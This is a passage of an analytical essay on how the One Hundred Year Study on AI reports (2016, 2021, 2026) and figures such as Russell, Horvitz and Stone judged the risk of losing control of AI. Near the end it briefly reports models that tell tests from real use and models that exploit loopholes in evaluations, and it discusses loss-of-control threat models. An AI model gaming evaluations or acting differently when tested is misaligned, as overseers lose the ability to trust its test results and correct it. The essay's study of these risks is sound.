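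Elsewhere Etzioni conceded more than his headline suggested. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years, though not urgent. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises a later article in which he proposed watching for signs that human-level AI was near, much as miners watched canaries for signs of toxic gas. His signs included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that can formulate their own learning problems. He thought the full Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person, would be passed too late to serve as a warning.

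This is a better argument than the survey because it gives a reason for waiting, which is that people can prepare once the signs appear. It works only if there is enough time to prepare between the first signs and the danger. The forum post said that building working self-driving cars and AI doctors would already force engineers to solve limited versions of the safety problem, but it left open whether those solutions would work for more general machines.

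### The case for the panel

Grosz and Stone offered the fullest defence of the report in 2018, though they did not reply to Russell or Tegmark by name. They explained that the panel discounted views at both extremes because it wanted an account by people at the centre of the field that would replace ideas from science fiction with a realistic basis for public debate. They cited the philosopher James Moor's remark that in ethical arguments people usually agree about values and disagree about facts. Experts could therefore help most by getting the facts right.

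Grosz and Stone's main factual point is that people misjudge machines by analogy with themselves. They explain that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, so a computer that has learned to drive will not necessarily fold laundry soon, even though a person who can drive can do both. General-purpose AI would be a further and much larger step. This was a useful correction for a public that was reading about robot uprisings, and a panel with about a year to work had good reason to spend its time on systems that existed.

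The defence is weaker on the long term. Russell was as much a practitioner as anyone on the panel, so a preference for practitioners' views was no reason to pass over his. Moor's remark doesn't apply to this dispute either, because Russell and Etzioni agreed about the likely date and disagreed about how to act under uncertainty, which knowing how current systems work does not settle. Grosz and Stone also write that the Standing Committee expects later panels to consider military AI, which the 2016 panel had left out, but they give no such assurance about loss of control.

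### Horvitz after the report

Horvitz presented the finding himself in a talk in December 2016. He listed "Loss of control of AI systems" among the memo's topics, and on a later slide, headed "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'", he quoted the panel's finding and its statement that no machines with lasting goals of their own existed. The slides don't criticise the finding, but they list, among the results of the AAAI panel of 2008–2009, a need to study how to specify and control the behaviour of AI systems, and the relevance of "containment". He evidently saw no conflict in presenting both the finding and the unfinished research.

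In July 2017 Horvitz wrote that people needed to discuss their disagreements about the possibility of superintelligence. He suggested working out specific ways things might go wrong and bringing in engineers who knew about software verification, security and failsafe design. This is close to what he had asked for in his 2014 memo, so he did not think the panel had settled the question.

### The open letters of 2023

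In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter includes the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Stone signed it. *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (Losey, 2023) reproduces a list of signatories that gives one of Stone's titles as "Chair of the 100 Year Study on AI" and includes Alan Mackworth, one of the seven people who wrote the 2016 panel's charge.

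Stone's reasons for signing the open letter were consistent with his view in 2016, except that he now thought AI was moving too fast for society to adapt. He told WIRED, in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. On Alabama Public Radio's *An open letter signed by tech leaders, researchers proposes delaying AI development* (2023), he compared the situation to jumping from the Model T to a national highway system with cars going 80 miles an hour, before anyone had thought about rules. He wanted time to study effects on politics and intellectual property, and to teach the public not to credit the models with abilities they lacked, but he did not expect the companies to stop.

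Horvitz opposed the pause. Jackson reports in *Microsoft's chief scientific officer says there's no need for a pause* that Horvitz found people's concern "reasonable" but wanted to "jump in, as opposed to pause". He was speaking as an executive of Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and had a commercial interest in carrying on. His view also matches his memo, in which he worried that anxiety might shut down useful research.

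He did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So did Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist on the 2016 panel, and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz. Mackworth, Russell, Tegmark and Dafoe also signed, as did Arkin, who in 2016 had been pleased to hear less from the experts of doom. The sentence gives no date or probability and does not mention loss of control, so Brynjolfsson could sign it without withdrawing the finding that no threat was imminent in 2016, though signing it is much harder to reconcile with treating the danger as a fantasy of the popular press.

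### Horvitz and Stone's joint list, and statements since

In April 2024 Horvitz and Stone endorsed the same position on loss of control when they co-wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting* with two colleagues (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). All four wrote as AI100's founder or as past, present or incoming chairs of its Standing Committee. They set out ten priorities for AI, the tenth of which is to examine possible catastrophes, including "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". They recommend failsafe designs, simulations of things going wrong and constant monitoring.

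They also call for laws to prevent the deployment of "powerful AI systems" that fail to meet standards of due diligence. Such laws would apply to a system because of what it can do, whichever industry uses it, whereas the 2016 panel had wanted separate rules for each industry. Stone could agree to this without giving up his personal view, since a person can think a catastrophe unlikely and still want someone to study it, as Horvitz did in 2015.

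Since then neither man has said much in public that bears directly on the 2016 finding. In a 2025 interview with ACM, the main society for computer scientists, Stone predicted that most sectors of the economy would need until nearly 2035 to realise the full potential of current generative AI. This forecast is about how fast people will adopt the technology and does not address control. In June 2026 Horvitz wrote on Microsoft's blog about biosecurity, another of the dangers named under the tenth priority.

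Russell's warnings have become more urgent. The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (February 2026) quotes him on the risk of AI systems "taking control", with human civilization as "collateral damage in that process". The danger he describes still requires no malice from the machine, as in his and Dafoe's reply to Etzioni.

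## What the 2021 and 2026 reports say, and how the 2016 claims have held up

### The standing questions

The Standing Committee wrote its 2015 charge for only one panel, so later panels could not compare their answers with the first panel's. For the second report, it drew up 12 standing questions that future panels could answer too. In its preface to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the committee traces the idea to Horvitz's remark that it takes at least two points to define a line. The committee also asked the second panel to reflect on the 2016 report and note what had changed.

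The questions cover the main advances in AI, the prospects for more general AI, the most pressing dangers, public sentiment and the role of governments, among other subjects. None of them mentions loss of control. A panel can bring it up under dangers or general AI, but can also answer every question the committee asked without discussing it.

The committee had also consulted more widely after feedback on the first report. It funded two workshops, one on AI predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and one on the use of AI in caring for people. It drew on both when it wrote the charge in 2019, which helps explain why the 2021 report dwells on harms that were already happening. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the panel of 17, which included specialists in law, sociology and philosophy. Only Julie Shah of MIT had also served on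 the 2016 panel. Stone now chaired the Standing Committee, and Horvitz had left it in 2019.

### What the 2021 panel expected of general AI

The panel defined general AI as systems with the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* says that all the leading applications were still narrow and that the field was far from producing a fully general system. The panel's definition is stricter than that of "general purpose" AI in the 2016 report, because a system might do many kinds of task without being built separately for each and still adapt less well than a person.

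The 2021 panel saw progress in learning without human labels, learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, and carrying skills over from one task to another. Much of the progress in learning without labels came from the transformer, a type of neural network suited to long sequences such as text. In training, the network receives an incomplete example, such as a sentence without its last word, and predicts what is missing. The prediction can be checked against the original text, so nobody has to label it. The panel noted that a transformer trained this way could match the best specialised systems on difficult tasks with little or no retraining. This already weakened the 2016 claim that every application needs years of research and its own careful construction.

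Even so, the panel called these methods early steps. It thought AI still lacked common sense, including an understanding of cause and effect and the ability to draw analogies. It said AI systems might never acquire common sense or general intelligence without a closer connection to the physical world. The panel gave no date for general AI and did not discuss in this answer whether people could control it.

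### Loss of control among the dangers of 2021

AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) raises a concern about control at the start that the 2016 panel had not expressed. The 2021 panel wrote that as AI systems become more capable and more deeply embedded in society's infrastructure, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning".

In the next sentence the panel mentioned research on making AI less dependent on explicit objectives, which people can easily specify badly. In a footnote it cited a progress report from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley centre that Russell had announced in the week of the first AI100 report. So the second panel took seriously the mechanism that Russell had accused the first of overlooking, but it said no more about it. After a sentence on machines that can spy and kill at scale, it devoted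 the rest of the answer to "many other important and subtler dangers at present".

The first of these dangers is techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can solve any social problem. The panel's example is a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped in 2018 because it had learned from past data to disadvantage women. The next three are treating statistical predictions as certainties in courts and policing, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. The panel didn't rank the dangers by importance, but the space it gave them leaves little doubt about its priorities. Brown University (2021) gave algorithmic discrimination and deliberate deception as its examples of the risks when it announced the report.

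The medical section contains a good small-scale example of a badly specified objective. Optum, a health services company, had an algorithm for finding patients who would benefit from extra care. Its designers excluded race but had it predict each patient's future cost as a stand-in for medical need. Care for Black patients cost $1,800 a year less than care for other patients with the same needs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. This was not loss of control, because people could find the fault and nothing in the system resisted correction. But it shows that the first half of Russell's argument, about objectives, applied to ordinary software in 2019.

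The panel was more hopeful about the same problem in its discussion of research challenges, where it called machines whose decisions align with "fluid and complex human values and preferences" an overarching and inspiring goal. It also warned that researchers who tune their work too closely to particular benchmarks can move further from AI that serves people's needs. This partly returns to Horvitz's 2014 question of how designers could specify safe behaviour, with the emphasis on what people value.

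### How the 2021 panel judged the first report

The second panel mainly criticized the first for being too abstract about harm. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2021) says that the first panel often balanced a possible harm with a vague account of a better future, to be reached "through careful deployment". The second panel wrote that by 2021 many of the harms were no longer hypothetical, and that they were not merely technological problems to solve. It also noted that the first panel had left out military uses, whereas governments now treated AI as a matter of national security.

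In this summary of the comparison, Littman and colleagues neither endorse nor withdraw the finding that AI was no imminent threat to humankind. Their criticism concerns bias, privacy, security and safety in systems already in use. It counts against the first panel's general optimism, but a critic of that optimism could easily agree with the finding.

### The 2026 report

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired a panel of 12, including Toby Walsh, who had also served in 2021. They answered the same 12 standing questions. Smith (2026) lists their 12 main takeaways in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

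The tenth is that some risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The panel adds that older ethical problems need more attention than before. Dietterich and Horvitz in 2015, and Grosz and Stone in 2018, had used the comparison with science fiction to reassure readers. The new panel no longer offers that reassurance for at least some risks.

The panel does not name those risks in the takeaway, and none of the 12 takeaways mentions loss of control. Two others suggest what the panel may have had in mind. One describes cybersecurity as an area where people abuse AI and where "powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms", which could include harm that no person intended. The other says military AI has gone from speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts. Either could involve a failure of control, but there is no such failure when a weapon does exactly what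 its operator wants. The takeaways therefore don't establish that the panel now regards loss of control as an emerging risk.

Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice* summarizes the report as finding that AI has "outrun both expectations and governance". The panel's eleventh takeaway supports the point about governance, describing it as fragmented, with little agreement among states on its direction. If a dangerous system did appear, countries would have few common rules for dealing with it.

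### Why the insiders underestimated progress

Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the notice for a talk by Wooldridge on 18 November, says the talk will look back at the 2021 predictions. It asks why the field's insiders underestimated how far researchers could get by building larger transformer models with more data and computing power.

Iyad Rahwan, a member of the 2026 panel who directs a research centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, discussed the 2021 report in a German interview, hpd's *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026). He thought the report had been very positive about rapid progress but had not predicted the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became a mainstream subject. According to Rahwan, researchers used to believe that more intelligent machines would require new scientific insights, but they found that they only had to scale up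 existing ideas.

His explanation fits the 2021 panel's answer on general AI. That panel identified the transformer as promising but expected that further ingredients would be necessary, and it misjudged how much scaling up the transformer would achieve. It also listed independent mathematical discovery as an unsolved challenge, and the 2026 panel includes mathematics among the fields that AI is already transforming.

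The explanation also makes the 2016 panel's forecast that AI would advance gradually, without sudden jumps in technique, less reassuring. Rahwan says abilities can appear suddenly when developers enlarge a network, even though the technique stays the same. Horvitz's distinction between slow refinement and a fast rise becomes harder to apply, because steady growth in data and computing power can abruptly change what a system can do.

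The 2026 panel thinks that scaling is running into limits. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that developers are running out of fresh, high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models has become too expensive. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. It does not conclude that progress will stop. Its last takeaway is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people just as much. It also warned readers that the report would be out of date by the time they read it.

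Members of the panel discussed control in a different sense in *The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'*, published in the Financial Times on 18 November. According to Stanford HAI's summary, they argued that deploying AI is a collective choice rather than a technological inevitability, so society has to stay involved. A society that treats deployment as inevitable might give up control without any machine taking it, which resembles Horvitz's slow route more than his fast one. Many choices about deployment may still be open. Erik Brynjolfsson, who served on the 2016 panel, told a Stanford HAI conference this autumn that he had never seen such a gap between AI's capabilities and "what's actually on the ground".

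### Checking the 2016 claims

The first panel's forecast period runs to 2030, so four years remain. A claim about 2016 can also be true even if later events are alarming, though it may be a poor guide to 2026. The Standing Committee expected mistakes and hoped in its preface that the first report would be useful "for both its failures and successes" in predicting AI's course.

The 2016 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence expected too little of general-purpose software, but it expected too much of self-driving cars. It predicted that autonomous transport would soon be commonplace and thought it would make traffic jams obsolete. Five years later, the second panel wrote that the predicted rapid progress in fully autonomous driving had "failed to materialize", although driverless vehicles were operating in a few places.

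#### No imminent threat: held

AI has not endangered humankind as a whole in the ten years since the 2016 report, and nothing has come to light to suggest that such a danger was close then. The absence of a catastrophe can be luck, but the panel claimed only that it had found no cause for concern about an imminent threat, and it was right on the evidence it had.

The same finding would not necessarily be right today. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises an expert assessment, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which found that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose a full loss-of-control risk but were improving in relevant areas. This is broadly reassuring about early 2026 but less so about the end of the decade, and the systems have improved in the months since.

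The assessment also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the reassurance. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A clean test result is weaker evidence when a model can do this, so developers may fail to detect a dangerous capability before they release the model.

#### No machines with lasting goals: undecided

The 2016 panel was right that no machine at the time had self-sustaining long-term goals. It also thought such machines were unlikely "in the near future". That forecast held for the next two or three years, but AI agents have put it in doubt if the panel meant the period up to 2030.

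Agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on their own. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that agents completed 66.3% of tasks in 2025 on OSWorld, a test of everyday work on a computer, up from a small fraction in 2024. OSWorld doesn't measure how long an agent can pursue an aim. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Bengio, asked in February what had changed since 2025, pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents that can work for extended periods.

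People still give these agents their tasks, so an agent that works for hours has a long-term goal in one sense, but hardly a self-sustaining one. The 2021 panel described research that comes closer, in which a system earns a reward for exploring anything new, whatever its task, though a programmer still chooses the reward.

According to AI Governance Tracker, some models also find loopholes in evaluations, meeting the measure of success without doing what the testers intended. This is the same problem as Optum's, except that the system itself finds the gap between the measure and the intention. A loophole in one test doesn't show that a model has a lasting aim, but it supports Dafoe and Russell's point that a machine can depart from people's wishes without one. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a survey of 272 experts, counts AI systems that pursue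 unintended goals among the emerging risks.

#### Only specialised systems: overtaken

The panel's description was accurate in 2016 but no longer applies. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Wooldridge says that since 2021 general-purpose tools have gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". A developer no longer has to build separate systems to translate, write code and answer questions about medicine.

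The 2016 panel contrasted general-purpose AI with systems that must be built separately for each task, and by that standard the older view does not hold. Someone could defend it by adopting the 2021 panel's definition, under which general AI must match the flexibility of human intelligence, but that would be a different claim.

This verdict is the most relevant to loss of control, because specialisation had been a kind of safeguard. A Go program could not write software or send email, even if it malfunctioned. A general-purpose model acting as an agent can do both, so an error in its objective can have effects in many more places.

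#### No superhuman robots: undecided

Nobody has built a race of superhuman robots, and the panel may well be right that none will exist by 2030. The panel also claimed that such robots are probably not even possible. Ten years without them can't confirm this stronger claim, which could be settled only by building them and so proving the panel wrong.

Still, the claim has lost some support. The 2021 panel thought AI would probably remain very far from human abilities without a closer connection to the physical world. Since then, according to the 2026 takeaways, AI has begun to transform mathematics, software development and the creative industries, fields people had thought it could not reach. None of these fields requires a body, so the difficulty of building reliable hardware is still a reason to doubt superhuman robots, but not superhuman software.

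#### Harm from fear: undecided

The 2016 panel predicted that AI would slow down or go underground if society approached it "primarily with fear and suspicion". That condition has not clearly been met, so the prediction remains untested. The 2026 panel describes investment in AI infrastructure as unprecedented in scale and speed, which suggests that public fear is not holding the technology back.

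People have resisted particular AI technologies and projects. In 2021 the second panel noted a worldwide backlash against face recognition and AI-generated pictures of people. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Votes like these could slow AI, but the centres also strain supplies of energy and fresh water, and voters may object to that without fearing AI.

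The first panel also said that fear would impede work on safety. So far, concern about control has coincided with more safety work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from July, has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk and another on controlling highly capable systems. It also covers how to specify a system's purpose and verify that the system works as specified, which Horvitz had asked about in 2014. In 2021, the second panel was already less critical of alarm than the first had been. It agreed that the media exaggerate AI's potential in both directions, but it thought the coverage had helped make the public aware of legitimate concerns.
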